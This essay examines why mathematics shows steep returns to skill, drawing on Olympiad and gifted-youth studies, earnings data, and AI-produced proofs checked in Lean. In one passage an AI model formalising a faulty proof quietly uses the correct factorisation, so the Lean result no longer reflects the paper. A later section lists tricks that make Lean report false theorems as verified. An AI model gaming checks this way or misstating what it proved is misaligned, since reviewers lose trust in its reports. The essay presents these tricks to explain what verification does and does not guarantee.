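# Mathematics and formally verifiable domains as the clearest case of steep returns to cognitive skill

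## What it means for skill to have steep returns

The returns to skill in a field are how much more a person or system achieves with a given increase in cognitive skill. Returns are steep when a small increase leads to a much better result, and flat when it leads to little or no improvement. Mathematics is the usual example of steep returns, and it is also one of the fields where artificial intelligence has recently advanced fastest.

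The idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to labour or land is the extra output from one more unit of it while everything else stays fixed. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking what the marginal return to intelligence is. In one of his examples, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and once the planes run out, hiring more pilots achieves little. Planes are a complement to pilots, and the complements of intelligence are the things without which more of it adds little, such as data, equipment, time or permission. Amodei also gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

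Forecasts about very capable AI depend heavily on how steep the returns to cognitive skill are. Amodei rejects both the extreme view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the opposite view that data and social factors already set the pace of progress, so that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. People who lean towards the sceptical view point to areas where exceptional ability seems to make little difference, such as earnings. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability and wage rose together over most of the range, but above €60,000 a year average ability stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below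 them. The study shows how able the men at each wage were, not how much more a given man would earn if he were abler. Even if ability greatly raised a man's chance of a top income, very able people are rare, so men of ordinary ability who had been helped by luck or family might still outnumber them among top earners.

Mathematics is the standard example of steep returns to skill. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many of his colleagues said that AI solving famous mathematical problems would be a sign that it was time to panic. AI has now solved some, and the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, reports that people claim on that basis that it will soon "solve physics" and cure cancer. These claims assume that whatever makes skill count for so much in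 mathematics is also present in physics and medicine.

### Three shapes

Suppose achievement is a function of skill, A = f(s). The steepness of returns at any level of skill is the slope, f′(s). The curve may rise ever faster, rise steadily, or level off. Typing is close to the steady case, since a typist who works ten per cent faster finishes about ten per cent more pages.

When returns to skill rise ever faster, the usual reason is that skill compounds. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and then takes twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have more layers of planning, and the same doubling at each of five layers would make a project take 32 times as long.

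Reliability compounds in a similar way. Suppose an argument has 50 steps that must all be right, errors are independent, and nobody catches them. Someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the whole argument about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, the success rate is 61 per cent. A modest gain in ability can therefore move a task, in the essay's words, from "unachievable" to "straightforward". But raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent lifts the success rate only from 61 to 95 per cent, and little remains to gain after that, so further skill shows only on longer arguments.

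Curves also level off when complements run short. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model of this. Research consists of many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and slow tasks hold back fast ones. In Jones's main example the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, which is also how average speed works over a journey with legs of equal length: however fast the traveller covers one leg, the time spent on the others remains. Let m be the share of research spending that goes to machines, and let machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

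[1 − m(1 − 1/√λ)]⁻²

With m at one third, which is roughly the share of research spending that does not go on labour, the formula gives these values:

| Machines become more productive by a factor of | Progress speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 2.04 |
| any amount, without limit | at most 2.25 |

On these assumptions, infinite intelligence would slightly more than double the pace of progress. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, the pace could increase by at most a factor of 4, and if it took over nine tenths, by at most a factor of 225. Jones therefore expects that a superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but might do so only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take a large share. Jones offers this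 contrast as an illustration and does not measure how much of mathematical research consists of thinking.

Similar shapes appear in arguments about self-improving machines, where *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes an intelligence "fizzle", a "combustion" and an "explosion".

Skill has no natural unit, so the shape of all such curves depends on the scale used. Psychologists assign IQ scores so that the population fits a bell curve, and the step from 100 to 110 may not be as large as the step from 140 to 150. Stretching the scale at the top could turn a curve that rises ever faster into a straight line. Comparisons between fields are safer. If the same rise on the same test goes with a doubling of output in one field and no change in another, returns over that range are steeper in the first, however the scale is labeled.

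### What counts as achievement

"Achievement" may mean the results a person produces, the person's rank among rivals, or the value of the work to other people. Within a field, the returns to skill can be steep in one of these senses and flat in another.

On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released hundreds of preprints (papers not yet reviewed by a journal), generated by one of its models, that reported solutions to or progress on 372 open mathematical problems. By the company's own count, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Measured by results, this was an extraordinary return on a rise in skill. Measured by value to others, the return was close to flat for the time being. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of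 the results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, but the saving is so small that Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon. Still, he thinks critics who stop there misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all the papers, they would do new things with them, some of practical value. The value would then come later, but it depends on mathematicians understanding the papers, which publication alone does not ensure.

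Rank is different again, because one person can rise only if another falls. If every mathematician became equally more skilled, they would prove more theorems but nobody's standing would change. Rank can also fail to reflect the quality of the work. The mathematician David Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that solving a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, "permanently elevated" his status. But he considers himself a much better mathematician for having devised certain definitions, one of which was the key ingredient of that proof.

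Wages reflect some mixture of rank and value to others, so the plateau among Swedish top earners is weak evidence about results. When people call the returns in mathematics steep, they are usually talking about results.

### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, meaning derived logically from definitions and statements that mathematicians already accept. One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. This argument covers every pair of even numbers, which checking pairs one by one could never do.

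A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as probably true but nobody has proved. A single counterexample, a case in which the statement fails, refutes a conjecture about all cases. Somebody might guess, for example, that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. This holds for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41, so the guess is false.

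In 2026 one well-known conjecture was disproved and another was proved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős proposed an answer in 1946 to how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. In May, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved it (The Washington Post, 2026). The conjecture proved in November was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude and published 17 million lines of formal proof the same day. Counterexamples are the less common kind of result, at least in OpenAI's October release, where Leech and colleagues count 78 among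 the 372 results.

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for other experts and leave out steps that those readers can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each follows from earlier ones by fixed rules that a computer can apply. People write and check formal proofs in software called proof assistants. The most relevant here is Lean, which Nature describes as an open-source formal programming language. As Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains, a proof assistant requires a justification for every step, so it rejects an argument that merely sounds logical. A small core program, the kernel, does the final checking.

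Lean checks a proof against a formal statement that someone has written. This statement is the specification, and it may not match what mathematicians meant by the original problem. Forty-two per cent of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean certificates, but four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

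### A claim about the field and a claim about training

People often claim both that more skill in mathematics yields much better results and that AI acquires mathematical skill unusually fast. The first claim is about the field and would be true or false even if computers did not exist, while the second is about how engineers train AI.

A line of calculus keeps them apart. If A = f(s) and skill changes over time, then achievement grows at the rate

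dA/dt = f′(s) × ds/dt

where f′(s) is the steepness of returns in the field and ds/dt is the speed at which the system gains skill. A flood of AI results in mathematics could come from a large value of either.

Arguments about training usually start from the verifier, which is any procedure, human or mechanical, that judges whether a proposed answer is right. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward whenever an automatic check accepts its answer. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. For Wei, five properties make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with the quality of the solution,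 and solutions can be ranked by quality as well as marked right or wrong. Similarly, Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that an AI can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. The Decoder, a news site, also reports larger and more measurable gains in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. This supports the law less than it seems to because, as Wei notes, tests that are hard to score rarely become popular. The record therefore contains little evidence of how AI performs on hard-to-check tasks.

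Steep returns and fast training can occur separately. A program learns noughts and crosses almost at once, but further skill brings no benefit because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Biology may combine steep returns with slow training. Amodei argues that returns to intelligence are high for discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known of the underlying bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general, and a small number of researchers make such discoveries repeatedly. But testing an idea of that kind requires an experiment with living cells, which may take weeks, so a model could not practise on millions of such ideas. Evidence on whether returns in mathematics are steep must therefore come from outside AI training, and the obvious source is the record of human mathematicians.

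### Four properties of mathematics

People commonly explain both claims by the same four properties.

Mathematics has an exact verifier, which accepts an answer only if it satisfies the question as formally stated. A correct proof counts no matter who found it or how strange it looks. An automatic check can also serve as the reward in training AI models.

There is also no noise in whether a proof is right, meaning no variation that comes from something other than the quality of the answer or the skill of whoever gave it. When there is a lot of noise, better thinking soon stops helping. Amodei's example is a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, whose motion even a very powerful AI could in general predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

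Someone trying to prove a conjecture has no opponent, so the problem does not become harder when they find a good approach. Traders and generals, by contrast, face people who adapt and may cancel the gain from a clever move.

Finally, results accumulate. Once a theorem is proved, later work can use it without repeating the proof. But accumulation doesn't necessarily speed a field up, because the easiest discoveries may be made first. Jones's model has a parameter, φ, that is positive if past progress makes further progress easier and negative if it makes further progress harder. Its sign in mathematics is an empirical question.

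Jones expects so much of superintelligence in pure mathematics for a fifth reason, which is that mathematicians need so little besides thought. They don't have to grow cells or wait for an accelerator. Poker shares this feature, even though its results are noisy and its players face active opponents. If this feature accounts for most of the steepness, then an exact check in a field that still depends on slow experiments would make AI easier to train there, but its skill would still count for less than it does in mathematics.

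## How unequal the contributions of mathematicians are

Contributions to mathematics are very unequal, even among people who were exceptional as teenagers. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils, with up to six from each country. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2018), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. By 2015 these contestants had published an average of 3.3 mathematical papers each, but one had published 264. The most cited contestant had 11,062 citations, about 7 per cent of the group's total.

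Luck or a good position can also make one person far more productive than another, so unequal output does not by itself show that skill is the cause. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is useful here because its scores measure problem-solving before a research career begins.

### Olympiad scores and later research

IMO contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. The average in these years was 16. The problems require no university mathematics but can be extremely hard. In one from 1988, contestants had to prove that if a and b are positive whole numbers and ab + 1 divides a² + b², then the quotient is a perfect square. For example, if a = 2 and b = 8, the quotient is 68/17 = 4.

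Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants from the same country and the same year. Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. The journal version (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) gives the same figure for publications but 4.3 per cent for citations, which is also the citation figure in the main table of the 2018 version. The 4.5 per cent figure comes from a calculation that adjusts for the income level of a contestant's country but not for the country itself.

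These differences add up over many points, so on this pattern a contestant with a perfect score would have about twice as many publications as one with an average score. Scores alone explain about 8 per cent of the variation in publications, so most of the inequality among contestants has other causes.

Publications seem to rise more steeply with score among the top scorers. Each extra point was associated with about 9 per cent more publications among gold medallists, compared with 3 per cent among bronze medallists. The estimate for gold medallists is rough because there were only 371 of them. An extra point near the maximum of 42 may also reflect a larger difference in skill than an extra point lower down.

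A high score might also help a career through the medal it earns, which could give a student confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants who had just reached a medal threshold with those who had just missed it. In 2000, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver, though two such contestants differ little in skill. After allowing for the usual effect of a point, they estimated that the better medal raised publications by about 1 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 12 per cent fewer publications to 17 per cent more. This gives no evidence that medals matter, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of five or six extra points.

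The best-known result concerns the Fields Medal, a prize that up to four mathematicians under 40 receive every four years. Among people with a doctorate in mathematics, IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win one as graduates of the ten leading programmes. Both versions of the study give this figure, which compares 145 gold medallists with 9,049 graduates. The regression results in the 2018 version imply that only about five of the 145 had won, so one or two more or fewer winners would have changed the ratio a lot.

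A modest difference in average achievement between two groups can produce a large difference in how often their members win very rare prizes, so the ratio does not mean that gold medallists do fifty times as much mathematics. Suppose achievement follows a bell curve in each group, and the abler group's average is one standard deviation higher. Its members are then 7 times as likely to be more than two standard deviations above the other group's average, and 43 times as likely to be more than four above it. The gaps in publications are much smaller. Gold medallists had about 3.5 times as many publications as other people who earned mathematics doctorates in the same year, and silver and bronze medallists had about 3.1 times as many.

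Former medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals from 1994 to 2018. Two of the four winners in 2026 had IMO gold medals, according to the IMO's announcement, *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). Early success in contests is therefore common among the most honoured mathematicians, though many of them did not have it.

### Differences within the top 1 per cent

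The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth offers a way to test whether ability stops mattering in science above a certain level, as some people believe. The study is following more than 5,000 Americans who, as young adolescents, did exceptionally well on the SAT, a university entrance exam.

In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 participants who had scored in the top 1 per cent for mathematics by the age of 13. Even within this group, people with higher scores were more likely to obtain a patent or publish a scientific paper over the following 25 years or so. The pattern held separately among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so the extra years that abler people spend in education cannot fully explain it.

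*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier comparison with a similar result. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 per cent, in a sample of 1,975. By the age of 33, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at the fifty leading American universities.

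Lubinski and colleagues followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 per cent on either the mathematical or the verbal part of the test. By their mid-thirties, just over half had a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law. The share was about a quarter in the cohorts from the top 1 per cent, and it is about 1 per cent in the general population. The men in Lewis Terman's older study of gifted children, which sceptics often cite, earned doctorates at much the same rate as the top 1 per cent cohorts.

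The researchers also compared the 380 with 586 people who had been graduate students at leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. The two groups were about equally likely to hold posts at top-50 universities, although the researchers had picked the 380 by a single test they took before the age of 13. About 27 per cent of the former graduate students had at least one patent, against 19 per cent of those who had qualified through the mathematical part of the test.

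These studies give good evidence against a threshold within the top 1 per cent. They are weaker evidence of how steep the returns are, because they mostly count people who reach a milestone, such as a first patent, rather than measure how much each person produces afterwards. Most participants also did not become mathematicians.

### Why output is so uneven

Test scores roughly follow a bell curve, with hardly anyone more than a few standard deviations from the average. Publication counts are far more uneven. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley proposed an explanation based on the output of scientists at research laboratories.

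Shockley argued that publishing a paper takes several separate abilities. A scientist must think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and persist with any changes the journal wants. If any one of these is missing there is no paper, so Shockley multiplied the eight factors together:

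P = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

where P is the scientist's productivity. A moderate advantage on every factor then becomes a very large advantage in output:

| Advantage on each factor concerned | Output if it applies to one factor | To four factors | To all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 25 per cent | 1.25 times | 2.4 times | 6.0 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | 25.6 times |

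The model also explains the shape of the whole distribution. Because output is a product of factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which tends towards a bell curve when there are many independent factors. Output itself then has a long upper tail, a shape called lognormal. If about two thirds of scientists were within a factor of 1.4 of the median on each of eight independent factors, the most productive tenth would write about 39 per cent of all papers, and the most productive hundredth about 9 per cent.

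Very uneven output is therefore compatible with quite ordinary differences between people. But it does not follow that returns to cognitive skill are steep. In the first column of results, someone who is 50 per cent better at one thing produces only 50 per cent more. The returns become steep only if cognitive skill improves several factors at once. If it improves k of them in proportion, output rises as the kth power of skill:

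A = c × sᵏ

where c stands for everything else. It seems likely that k is more than 1, since the same intelligence that helps a mathematician solve a problem should also help in choosing it and in seeing which results matter. It is less obvious that intelligence makes anyone more determined to submit a paper. The model itself gives no value for k, and some of the factors may reflect luck or circumstances as much as ability.

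### Earnings

The usual counterexample to steep returns is the plateau in ability that Keuschnigg and colleagues found among top earners in Sweden. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, an essay on a personal blog, explains a model by Denrell and Liu that produces a similar plateau. In the model, simulated people attempt a series of tasks, and each success makes the next one more likely. Someone of moderate skill who succeeds early by luck may reach a very high score. Early luck adds little for highly skilled people, who would have scored well anyway and are too rare to fill the top ranks.

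But the plateau may not exist outside Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish men, who also took a test during military service. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar for the bottom 90 per cent of earners, but the Finnish curve becomes steeper in the top 10 per cent. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners averaged 12 percentiles higher in ability than men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who averaged 8 percentiles higher than men at the 80th.

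Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later added data from Norway. Their study covers over 350,000 men in each of the two countries, and ability again rises most steeply among the highest earners, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery but suggests possible reasons. One is that business owners can often take their earnings as capital income, which does not count as wages. This would matter most at the top. In Finland, however, leaving out income from self-employment made little difference. Another possibility is that Swedes who later became top earners did not try very hard on the test.

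The Swedish sample is also much more selective. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), a post on a lawyer's blog, quotes the rules the Swedish researchers used to narrow their sample from 670,203 men who had entered the labour market to 59,387. One rule required 11 years of earnings around the age of 40. If the selection removed many of the ablest top earners, it could have created the plateau. But Terviö applied the same 11-year requirement to the Finnish data and the shape hardly changed, so that rule probably didn't cause the plateau.

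The plateau could also be real and specific to Sweden. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* used Swedish records to show that pay in finance rose greatly although its workers became no more talented. High pay in such an industry may reflect a favourable position more than ability. Terviö could not think why pay at the top would work so differently in two such similar countries.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we ask how earnings change with ability. In Finland average earnings rise with ability throughout the range, and faster near the top. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* cites two analyses of Swedish conscripts in which the link between ability and earnings was fairly stable. In one, earnings rose most steeply with ability among men with the lowest scores, and at about a constant rate among everyone else. So earnings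 may keep rising with ability at high levels in Sweden too.

The Finnish records also suggest that returns to cognitive skill are steep outside mathematics. Terviö cites work by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest spatial reasoning score became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who scored below the median.

### Training and opportunity

IMO scores are an imperfect measure of the skill that research requires. Before the 1988 contest, none of the six members of the Australian problem committee could solve a problem about ab + 1. They sent it to four of the country's leading number theorists, who also failed to solve it in six hours. Eleven contestants then solved it perfectly. The number theorists were presumably much better at research than the teenagers, but the teenagers had practised this kind of problem.

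The returns to a skill are the same whether people are born with it or acquire it. But if training raises contest scores without making people better at research, scores become a noisier measure of research skill, which makes skill look less important than it is. Enthusiasm would have the opposite effect, because teenagers who love mathematics probably practise more for the contest and are also more likely to stay in the field.

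Opportunity matters a great deal. At the same IMO score, contestants from low-income countries published about 29 per cent less than those from high-income countries and received about 43 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaulé give these gaps as 34 and 56 per cent, which are differences in logarithms. Contestants from low-income countries were also about 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, equivalent to the effect of scoring 15 points fewer at the IMO.

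Contestants from poor countries do not seem to have inflated their scores by training harder for the contest, which might have explained the gap. The 2018 version shows that they were less likely to have competed before, and that most of the gap arises because fewer of them took a doctorate. Among those who did, the difference in publications was smaller and statistically uncertain. Agarwal and Gaulé cannot say how much of the gap is due to weak universities at home and how much to a preference for better-paid careers.

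Mathematicians may not need accelerators or cell cultures, but they need teachers and a job that leaves them time for research, and they have to compete for such jobs. These also complement skill. In Shockley's terms, they are factors multiplied with intelligence, so a very low value for any of them can cancel out high intelligence.

### Discoveries made more than once

Even a perfect measure of each mathematician's skill and output would not show how much mathematics would have lost without that person. If someone else would soon have found the same result, the mathematician only brought it forward. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently developed non-Euclidean geometry. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger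 numbers. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent discovery or invention across science and technology in 1922.

The sociologist Robert Merton agreed in 1961 that such multiple discoveries were common but did not conclude that genius was unimportant. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and that it took about 30 other scientists to match them. On this view, a genius can be replaced, but only by many people, some of them also geniuses. For example, Newton's nearest substitute was Leibniz, not an average mathematician.

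How much sooner an exceptional mathematician brings a result depends on how hard the problem is for everyone else. Suppose one exceptional mathematician has a 20 per cent chance per year of solving a problem, and 20 others have a 1 per cent chance each. The others would need about 5 years on average without the exceptional one, and about 2.5 years with them. Someone 20 times as productive as each colleague therefore shortens the wait by only 2.5 years. But if the problem is so hard for the others that each has only a 0.01 per cent chance per year, they would need about 500 years without the exceptional mathematician, and about 5 years with them.

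The Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional shapes are equivalent to a sphere, may be a problem of the second kind. It had gone unproved for about a century when Grigori Perelman, who had a perfect score at the 1982 IMO, proved it in 2002. The mathematician Bruce Kleiner, whom Agarwal and Gaulé quote, thought that the proof "could have happened 100 years from now, or never". Nobody can check that guess, and most theorems are much easier for someone else to prove. But if Kleiner was right, small differences in skill at the very top matter most on the hardest problems, where almost nobody else could do the same work.

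## What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Experts, including Bruce Kleiner, spent about three years checking Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture before mathematicians generally accepted it. In November 2026, volunteers established in one day that a far longer proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, was correct, because the proof was formal and computers could check it.

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, which a machine could check (Nesterov 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Each statement either is an axiom, which needs no proof, or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from A and "if A then B". The last statement is the theorem. To Nesterov's knowledge, no mathematician ever submitted an article written strictly in this way.

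The obstacle to writing formal proofs was labour. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof was about 500,000 lines long. AI has now removed most of this labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

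### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can look like this:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩

#print axioms sum_of_evens
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, m and n. The second states the assumptions that m = 2a for some number a and n = 2b for some number b. The third states the claim that m + n is twice some number c, and the word "by" marks the start of the proof. The two lines beginning with "obtain" extract a and b from the assumptions so the proof can use them. The line beginning with "exact" gives a + b as c and calls a routine named omega to do the remaining arithmetic.

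Lean translates these instructions into a proof term, a single expression that contains every step. The kernel then checks the term by working out its type. An object's type is the kind of object it is, so the type of 7 is "natural number". In Lean, every statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. A proof of "if A then B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel accepts the proof if the term's type is the statement of the theorem.

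Nobody has to trust omega or the software that does the translation, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce. De Moura, who created Lean, calls the translating software "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The last line of the example prints the axioms the proof depends on. Lean has three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians choose an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets them treat related objects as the same, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

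Proofs can also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already formalised in Lean. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

### Checking and finding

In the seventeenth century, Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* notes that it took until 1903 for someone to prove him wrong by finding the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm the factors with one multiplication.

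Proofs are also easier to check than to find. A computer checks a proof in Hilbert's sense by comparing each statement in the list with the axioms and the earlier statements, which always ends in a yes or a no. To find a proof, it could in principle generate every possible text and check each in turn. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts that are 100 symbols long, and if the statement has no proof, the search never ends. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

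The search does end if it covers only proofs up to some fixed length. This bounded problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is also one of the hardest in that class, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve all the others. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, and most computer scientists expect that none does. If they are right, skill at finding proofs will always be valuable, however fast checking becomes.

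### Statements that do not mean what they seem to mean

A formal statement may not be the one people had in mind, and the kernel cannot tell. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, but omits the requirement that a, b and c be positive. Anyone asked to settle it could refute it in one line, and Lean would accept the refutation, even though it would have nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

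Such slips are common even among specialists. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains formal statements of 50 theorems from a leading journal. After people had written and reviewed the statements, AI models found mistakes in 11 of them. Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections of this kind.

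The best protection is a short statement that uses only definitions from Mathlib, which experts have checked. Some problems cannot yet be stated this way. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

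Buzzard thinks the proof in Axiom's code is the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not rule out a definition so loose that it covered every group, because the theorem would then be true but trivial.

A formal statement can also be correct but weaker than the theorem it accompanies. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

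Even when the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper, the code may prove it differently. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, so Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

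Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five. They accept that the code shows the theorem is correct and do not say the paper is wrong, but the written proof still needs its own referees.

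### Gaps and faulty kernels

Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. This is convenient for work in progress, but it would also let someone pass off any statement as proved, as would adding the desired conclusion as a new axiom. Both shortcuts show up in the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a demonstration by the pseudonymous author Sonny, shows which check catches which trick. It has one honest Lean file and six deceptive ones, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean reports that all seven built successfully.

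| Trick | Files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading definition or type | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
| An added axiom or a placeholder | 2 | Printing the list of axioms |
| A way of skipping the kernel | 1 | Running the proof through the kernel again |

Errors in the kernel are rarer, but they are the most serious because they could make any statement provable. For example, on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof relied on a bug that stopped the kernel from checking part of certain definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and the developers had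 a fix ready within an hour of the report.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, a kernel that another programmer wrote independently in a different language. De Moura explains that the copy of nanoda was a week out of date and contained an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt second checkers altogether, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura soon had counterexamples, because in the same week an AI model specialised in security found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they show that a second kernel can help, but not how often it would matter in ordinary use.

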